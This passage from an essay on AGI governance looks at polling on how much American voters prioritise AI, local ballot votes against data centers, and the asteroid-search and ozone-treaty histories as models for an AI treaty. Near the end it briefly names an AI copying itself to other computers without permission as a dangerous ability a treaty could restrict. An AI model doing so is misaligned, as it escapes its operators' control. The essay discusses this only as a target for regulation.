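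Listing AI as an option made only a small difference. In June, under 0.5% of people named it in Gallup's open question, and 4% chose it when Echelon Insights put it on a list and allowed two choices. AI's share was much higher in the AP-NORC poll. The five shares reported from that poll add up to 337%, so people could evidently give several answers and choose AI without leaving out the economy. Some of the increase may reflect growing concern, since a lot had happened since June. But Gallup's figure hardly changed between June and September, which suggests that the question format accounts for most of the increase.

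Coleman and colleagues found the same pattern with human extinction, which Americans rated much lower once they had to compare it with other issues. These responses are consistent, because someone can worry about many issues but can rank only one first.

Alec Tyson, a pollster at Ipsos, thinks AI ranks low partly because other issues crowd it out. He is quoted in techyes' *Ai midterm elections data centers jobs* (2026) as saying there is only so much "oxygen" for top issues. When Ipsos asks people what is on their minds, AI and data centers are not near the top of the list, "at least not yet." If Tyson is right, AI could rise in the rankings just because inflation fell or the war ended, even if nothing new happened in AI.

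A sense of powerlessness may also keep AI low among voters' priorities. Theusch told Ortutay and Sanders, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." A voter who feels that way has little reason to judge candidates on AI. The polls don't measure how common the feeling is, though ControlAI's staff met the same defeatism among British legislators.

Campaigners tend to quote the 73%, and opponents of regulation can quote the 1%. The concern figures are a better guide to how people would vote in a referendum on AI safety standards, though support usually shrinks once an opposing campaign starts advertising. The 1% is more useful for predicting whether a member of Congress will lose a seat over AI. Neither figure measures how dangerous AI is. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for warning about AI, said in response to the Reuters/Ipsos poll that AI is not most Americans'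 top concern and shouldn't be.

### Why a legislator can ignore a popular cause

Legislators care about how many people would change their vote over an issue. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a House district, and 80% of them want strict AI rules while 20% oppose them. If 1% of the supporters would switch candidates over the issue, that is 2,400 votes. If the opponents care more, perhaps because they work in the industry or expect a data center to bring construction jobs, and 5% of them would switch, that is 3,000 votes. A representative who sides with the 80% would then lose a net 600 votes. If 2% of the supporters would switch, the representative would gain a net 1,800.

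The figures are invented, but they show why campaigners might do better to make existing supporters care more than to win over the remaining opponents. In this district, converting another 5% of voters (15,000 people) would turn the loss into a gain of only 300 votes. If one more supporter in every hundred cared enough to switch, the gain would be 1,800. Healy and Malhotra documented voters' indifference to disaster preparedness, and the same logic explains why that indifference leaves politicians with so little reason to pay for it.

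Senior congressional staffers also seem to think voters rank AI low. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey, asked them which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Inflation and the cost of living was chosen by 93% of staffers, and AI and data centers by 6%, with almost no difference between the parties. The staffers answered before the Hugging Face breach, but they were right about what would dominate the campaign.

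Neither party had much to gain from the issue. AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who wants more regulation, told Ortutay and Sanders that Democrats probably wouldn't do a better job. Since neither party has a clear lead in trust, either could try to win votes on AI, but it would first have to persuade voters that it would act, and then that they should care enough about the issue to vote on it.

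Congress passes many laws that few voters have heard of, usually because committee chairs, party leaders and the president want them or at least don't mind. But when those people object, as Trump and Speaker Mike Johnson did in September, voters who rank an issue low put little pressure on them to give way.

That pressure may grow somewhat in January, when Democrats take control of Congress, because their voters worry more about AI. In a September 18–21 survey, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

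### Data centers, where voters did act

AI did move votes when the issue was data centers nearby. On November 3, by CNBC's count, 41 local ballot measures in 10 states proposed restrictions on data center construction. Voters sided against data centers in nearly all of them. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

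Opponents of data centers cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. Before the election, PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* also described complaints about noise and falling property values. Homeowners can check most of these themselves, for example by reading their electricity bills or listening for cooling fans. They can't observe the risk of losing control of AI in the same way, and no local vote would remove it.

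The towns that voted are not a random sample, since measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organized. But national polls also found majority opposition. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that in May, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, and 48% of all Americans were strongly opposed. In September, Quinnipiac found 72% against one in their community and 21% in favor.

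Voters can support AI development and still oppose a data center near their home. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) cites a CNBC poll in which nearly 55% of Trump's MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27% favored a pause. But 40% opposed a data center within 10 miles of their home, and 29% were in favor. They get the benefits of AI wherever the data centers are, so they lose nothing by wanting them built elsewhere.

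The local, visible costs only partly explain the November results. A ballot measure also lets people vote on one issue without giving up another. Someone who cares mostly about inflation can vote against a data center and still choose a candidate for Congress based on inflation. Safety standards for AI companies, which had 86% support in a poll, might also pass by a wide margin if they were on a ballot by themselves. Federal law has no such procedure, so anyone who wants national rules has to get them through candidates whom voters choose for other reasons.

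Some evidence suggests that data centers matter in those contests too. Pew found that 61% of voters dislike elected officials' support for building data centers in their area, while 8% like it. Among Republican voters, the figures were 44% and 14%. EconoTimes reports that 30% of registered voters in Gallup's October survey rated data-center construction as extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran. Gallup let people rate every issue highly, so the 30% isn't comparable to the 1% in its open question. Still, a local official has more reason to worry about losing votes for approving a data center than a senator has for blocking an AI safety bill.

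Local opposition to data centers does less for AGI governance than campaigners might hope. A developer could satisfy many local opponents by paying for its own power supply, using less water or moving to another county, and then train the same model. If enough places refused, a shortage of computing power could slow AI progress, but it would slow careful and careless developers alike. The more useful result for safety campaigners may be a network of organized voters who already distrust AI companies, though those voters would still need a reason to care about the models being trained in the data centers.

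### Whether AI changed any midterm result

As of early December, nobody appears to have shown that a candidate's position on AI policy decided a House or Senate race. AI policy is also unlikely to explain the Democrats' national victory. Before the election, Kiley and colleagues found Democrats ahead by 8 percentage points among registered voters, a lead that AI could hardly have produced when voters trusted the two parties about equally to handle it. About 44% of voters regarded their choice as a vote against Trump, and the economy was the top issue for supporters of both parties.

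By a rough calculation, AI could have decided an extremely close race but would have had no noticeable effect on most others. Suppose that 4% of voters consider AI one of the two biggest issues, as in the Echelon Insights poll, and that they would otherwise have split evenly between the candidates. If one candidate's position on AI wins 60% of them, the margin shifts by 0.8 points (4% of the vote multiplied by a 20-point lead). If only 1% vote on AI, it shifts by 0.2 points. Data centers could have had a larger effect in places where a project was in dispute and the candidates disagreed about it.

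Spending by the AI industry and its opponents complicates the question, because a group that dislikes a candidate's position on AI can defeat that candidate with advertisements about other issues. To isolate the effect of AI policy, researchers would need to find races in which the candidates clearly disagreed about it and compare the results with otherwise similar districts. Interviewing the same voters before and after the campaign would be better still, because it could show whether learning a candidate's position on AI changed anyone's vote.

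## How asteroids and ozone loss reached the policy agenda

Governments have sometimes acted on risks that hardly any voter would name as the country's biggest problem. NASA has searched systematically for dangerous asteroids since 1998, although no impact in recorded history has caused a major disaster. In 1987, governments agreed to cut ozone-destroying chemicals before scientists had confirmed that these were causing the hole over Antarctica. Both efforts took more than a decade to get from a scientific paper to an official commitment, and both had advantages that AGI governance lacks.

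### The search for large asteroids

In 1980, the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and two chemists proposed that a huge asteroid had wiped out the dinosaurs. Their main evidence was a thin layer of clay rich in iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but common in asteroids. For the next ten years, governments did very little about the risk of another such impact.

Around 1990, a committee of the US House of Representatives took up the threat of asteroid impacts. It considered an impact very unlikely but thought it "only prudent to assess the nature of the threat" (quoted in Morrison, 2002, *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*). At Congress's request, NASA produced a plan in 1992, *The Spaceguard Survey*. It concentrated on asteroids more than 1 km across, which could throw up enough dust to cool the planet and ruin harvests worldwide. At the existing rate,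 astronomers would have needed more than a century to find nearly all of them. With six new telescopes, costing about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run, NASA expected to find over 90% within two decades. A search reduces the risk because it either shows that no asteroid is on course to hit Earth or gives decades of warning in which to deflect one.

Nobody built the six telescopes. Then, in July 1994, pieces of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark scars that amateurs could see through small telescopes. Morrison (2000) reports in *NEO News* that Congress asked NASA that same week for a way to find the dangerous objects within ten years. Wiener argues that people normally get no chance to learn from catastrophes this rare. This time, they could watch one happen to another planet. Even so, NASA effectively rejected the plan that its own expert committee drew up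 in 1995.

NASA changed its position in the spring of 1998, after several television documentaries and a false alarm about an asteroid. On May 21, NASA's Carl Pilcher told a House subcommittee that the agency was committed to finding 90% of near-Earth objects over 1 km within ten years. NASA promised to raise its search budget to about $3.5 million a year. The Christian Science Monitor's *If Asteroids Drop In, Will We See Them Coming?* noted that day that the film *Deep Impact* was in theaters and *Armageddon* was coming soon. According to *Asteroids* (1998), a memo on the hearing, the subcommittee's chairman credited George Brown, a California Democrat who had pressed successive administrations on the subject for years. This fits Kingdon's account well, because a plan had been available since 1992, the issue had a persistent advocate, and the public was paying attention.

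### What a number and a deadline achieved

Once NASA had a numerical target and a deadline, anyone could check its progress. In August 2000, two years after the films had left theaters and eight years before the deadline, Morrison announced that astronomers had found 410 of an estimated 900 large asteroids, about half of what they needed. The astronomer Alan Harris replied that they were working only half as fast as they should be and would reach the goal around 2015.

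NASA reached the goal at the end of 2010, about two years late, according to Landis, Johnson and Fast in *NASA’s Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*. It did so mostly by refurbishing old telescopes. By an undated NASA count, it had found 874 of the asteroids, or 95%, and had about 50 left to find.

Because the first search was going well, a NASA team studied smaller objects in 2003. In 2005, Congress set a harder target, giving the agency until 2020 to find 90% of objects at least 140 meters across, which could devastate a region. But it provided no money. NASA replied that "due to current budget constraints" it could not start a new program, and the B612 Foundation, a nonprofit that works on asteroid defense, complained to Congress about this reply. In a statement, the House Science Committee also expressed disappointment that NASA had not recommended a plan or a budget.

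The funding came later, mostly for other reasons. The figures below are from Dreier (2019), *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*.

| Fiscal year | NASA's asteroid-defense budget | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $3.7 million | Nothing, four years after the law |
| 2012 | $20.4 million | A plan to send astronauts to an asteroid |
| 2014 | $40.5 million | A plan to move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon |
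| 2019 | $157 million | A spacecraft to test deflection |

Dreier, of The Planetary Society, a space advocacy group, points out that the arguments for the search were the same in 2010 as in 2005. The difference was that NASA now needed to find asteroids for astronauts to visit. Congress then began funding the deflection test before NASA had formally proposed it, probably because a laboratory in Maryland needed a new planetary mission. This account is inferred from timing, but NASA's budget requests did cite the astronaut missions as a reason for the increases. A 2010 National Research Council report also helped. The 2013 explosion of an asteroid over Chelyabinsk, Russia, which injured more than 1,000 people, came too late to explain the 2014 increase.

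Astronomers had found about 15% of the 140-meter objects by around 2009, according to *NASA Needs More Money to Hunt Killer Space Rocks, Report Says*. The share rose to 24% in 2014 and 45% in April 2025, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). NASA missed the 2020 deadline by a wide margin. In 2022 Congress responded by requiring a progress report every year until NASA reaches 90%, and in May 2025 it held a hearing partly to check progress toward the target, according to the House Science Committee's *From Detection to Deflection* (2025). Because of the target, Congress kept asking about progress for twenty years, but the target didn't provide money for telescopes or staff. In May 2025 NASA's planetary defense office still had only one full-time civil servant overseeing it.

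A new $1.6 billion space telescope, NEO Surveyor, should speed up the search, but NASA (2026) was still building it in October. If it launches at its latest planned date, June 2028, and takes the full 12 years to reach 90%, NASA will meet the 2005 target two decades late.

NASA has made more progress on what to do about a dangerous asteroid. In September 2022 it deliberately crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and changed its orbit. NASA must also notify the White House, Congress and other agencies if an object more than 10 meters across has at least a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. The asteroid 2024 YR4 passed that threshold in January 2025, and NASA sent the warnings and also told the UN. A month later, better measurements all but ruled out an impact. This rule is a working version of the tripwires that campaigners want for AI, and it works because astronomers can calculate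 the probability of an impact from an asteroid's orbit.

Asteroids got this treatment first even though the estimated risk from them is lower than that from AI. Morrison put each person's chance of dying in a large impact at about one in a million per year, or 0.001% per decade. The superforecasters' estimate for extinction through AI, about 0.05% per decade, is 50 times as high, and the AI experts' estimate is 400 times as high. The size of these figures probably mattered less to officials than the fact that the asteroid figure is a calculation and the AI figures are guesses. It also helped that the first asteroid search cost only a few million dollars a year and that no industry opposed it.

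### The ozone treaty

Ozone is a harder case than asteroids, because protecting it meant taking a product away from the companies that made it. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper predicting that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would damage the ozone layer. Nobody had yet observed any loss. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere intact, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone and is left unchanged, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer would let through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

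DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, told Congress that it would stop making them if credible evidence showed that they threatened people's health. *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) suggests that the company probably never expected to have to keep the promise. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses of CFCs kept growing.

In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention. It set no limits on CFCs. It committed them to sharing research and continuing to meet, and they also agreed to work toward a protocol with real obligations. Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Satellites had recorded the same thing, but according to *Lessons from Ozone*, NASA's software had flagged the readings as errors. (An AGI observatory like the one Glenn's panel proposed could make the same mistake if it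 threw out results that looked implausible.)

Because the convention already existed, negotiators could go straight to the question of limits, and they signed the Montreal Protocol 30 months after Vienna. Scientists announced the measurements that tied the Antarctic hole firmly to CFCs two weeks after the signing. The first limits were too weak to save the ozone layer, but governments kept tightening them:

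| Year | Agreement | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Vienna Convention | Research and regular meetings, no limits |
| 1987 | Montreal Protocol | Halve production and use of five CFCs by the end of the 1990s |
| 1990 | London | End CFCs by 2000; a fund to help poorer countries comply |
| 1992 | Copenhagen | Richer countries end CFCs by 1996 |
| 2016 | Kigali | Cut hydrofluorocarbons, substitutes that warm the climate |

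The Montreal Protocol made it unusually easy to tighten limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment that each country must ratify. But the parties can vote to tighten the limits on a chemical already on the list, and the new limits bind everyone without another round of ratification. Parties to an AI treaty with the same clause could lower a threshold for computing power as developers learned to build more capable systems with less of it.

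### Why the limits held

Governments negotiating the Montreal Protocol argued from the same evidence. About 150 scientists from several countries had already written a joint assessment, which made it harder for any government to rely on a model that favored its own position. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme have since published an assessment every four years, and the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) calls these assessments "direct scientific input" to the treaty process. Hundreds of experts are contributing to the next one, due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The UN's scientific panel on AI resembles this system in some ways, but governments can respond to ozone findings by tightening an existing treaty, and they have no comparable treaty for AI.

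American industry stopped resisting an international agreement in 1986. The US government was moving toward new domestic rules, and American companies preferred limits that also bound their European and Japanese competitors. DuPont thought it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them, and CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. In March 1988, after a new scientific review found ozone loss well beyond Antarctica, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. The science may have persuaded its leaders, but the company also stood to gain from selling the replacements.

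The treaty used trade restrictions to discourage countries from staying out. Members stopped buying CFCs from non-members, and later stopped selling to them. In the earlier example of five countries with leading AI developers, each was 7 units better off letting the others slow down. If each member of a treaty restricted trade with outsiders, and an outsider lost 2 units from each restriction, it would lose 6 units when the treaty had three members and still do better to stay out, but with four members it would lose 8 and do better to join.

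Trade measures work only after enough countries have joined. The Montreal negotiators allowed for this by making the treaty take effect only when at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it. The fund for poorer countries then helped bring in China and India. A treaty without trade measures is much easier to leave. The Paris climate agreement, for example, imposes no penalty for withdrawing. Zaelke notes in *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice* that the United States' latest withdrawal from the agreement took effect in January 2026.

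Only about two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol on the day it opened for signature in 1987, and the treaty took until 2009 to reach every country. The Center for Humane Technology's *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), a podcast that draws lessons for AI, exaggerates how united governments were at the start by describing 198 nations coming together in Montreal in 1987. The actual history is better news for AI, because it means a treaty can start small.

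Members have since phased out about 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls, according to the International Science Council's *Happy birthday to the Montreal Protocol* (2022). Recovery is slow, and WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) projects that Antarctic ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2066. Unusual weather made the 2026 hole the seventh largest in 48 years, but NOAA (2026) says it would have been larger without the reductions. The treaty also exempts CFCs used as raw materials for other products, on the assumption that little of the gas escapes. More is escaping than expected, and Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these emissions, along with space debris, could delay recovery by up to a decade. An exemption for AI research could also rest on an assumption that turns out to be wrong.

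### Comparison with AGI governance

| Feature | Asteroids | CFCs | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed measurement | Share of the estimated population found | Tons produced; gases in the air | Computing power, a rough proxy; no agreed measure of danger |
| Cost of acting | A few million dollars a year at first | Moderate, and lower than industry had predicted | Low for audits, very high for a halt |
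| Number of producers | None | A few dozen companies, with DuPont making about a quarter | A handful of leading developers, mostly American and Chinese |
| Substitutes | None needed | Ready within years | Specialized AI for some tasks |
| Gain from defecting | None | Small | Possibly a decisive commercial or military lead |
| Time available | Usually decades | Decades | Unknown, perhaps only a few years |

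The small number of producers favors an AGI treaty, which would have to bind fewer companies than the Montreal Protocol did. Even fewer companies make the most advanced chips. Baxter's *The Architecture of the Threshold* proposes using that bottleneck for a treaty modeled on Montreal, with a verifiable limit on the size of training runs.

Limits on AI development would be much harder to verify than the ban on CFCs. When emissions of one banned CFC unexpectedly rose in the 2010s, scientists detected the increase from air samples, without entering a factory, and traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell after the authorities cracked down. Large data centers are also hard to hide, but an outsider can't easily tell whether one is training a new model or answering customers' questions. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk that proposes a treaty with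 an international monitoring body, acknowledges that telling benign AI work from dangerous work is one of the main difficulties.

The largest difference between these cases and AGI is time. It took 18 years to get from the Alvarez paper to NASA's commitment, and 13 to get from Molina and Rowland's paper to the Montreal Protocol. If AGI took as long, counting from the 2023 letter that called for a pause, the first binding agreement would come between 2036 and 2041. Counting from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which brought the subject to a wide audience, it would come between 2027 and 2032. Delay is also less dangerous with asteroids. NASA will probably be twenty years late with its second target and suffer no consequences, because a serious impact in that time is very unlikely, but a government that was twenty years late with AGI might not get another chance to act.

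### Which lessons carry over

The most useful lesson seems to be that governments should agree on a convention early. The Vienna Convention required almost nothing of its signatories, but it gave them a forum for responding when the Antarctic ozone hole was reported two months later. The framework convention that Glenn's panel proposed could do the same for AGI, though it could also stall as the climate convention did.

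Countable targets can also be used for AGI, provided they measure governance instead of danger. Nobody can say what share of the risk from AGI a government has removed, but a legislature could require that, by a fixed date, independent evaluators examine 90% of frontier models before their developers use them internally. Anyone could then calculate the shortfall, as Harris did with asteroids. The target would also need its own budget from the start, or it could be missed, as the 2005 law's target was.

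DuPont's change of position suggests that strict rules at home can lead companies to support rules abroad. California, New York and the EU have already put some of this pressure on AI companies. Trade measures are more difficult. The obvious penalty for staying out of an AI treaty would be losing access to advanced chips, but the United States already restricts China's access for other reasons, so this threat would give China a reason to join only if joining would end the restrictions.

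### The reply that AGI is too valuable

Skeptics of the comparison can reasonably say that the ozone treaty succeeded because the companies had so little at stake. DuPont could give up 2% of its revenue and sell a replacement to the same customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have no other business, and a government that expects AGI to bring military superiority would not give it up to avoid trade restrictions. *The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol* argues that the treaty's lessons are hard to transfer even to climate change. They may be harder still to apply to AGI, because governments could expect a military advantage from it that they do not expect from burning more coal.

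This is a strong argument against using the treaty as a model for an outright ban on AGI, but a weaker one against limits that leave most of the profit in place. Under most proposals, companies would keep their existing models and give up only the extra value of the next ones.

The Montreal negotiators began with only five CFCs and three related gases used in fire extinguishers, and the list has since grown to nearly 100 ozone-depleting chemicals. An AI treaty could likewise start with dangerous abilities that hardly anyone expects to make money from, such as an AI's ability to copy itself to other computers without permission or to help build biological weapons. Self-improvement would be much harder to restrict, because developers think it is how they will beat their competitors.
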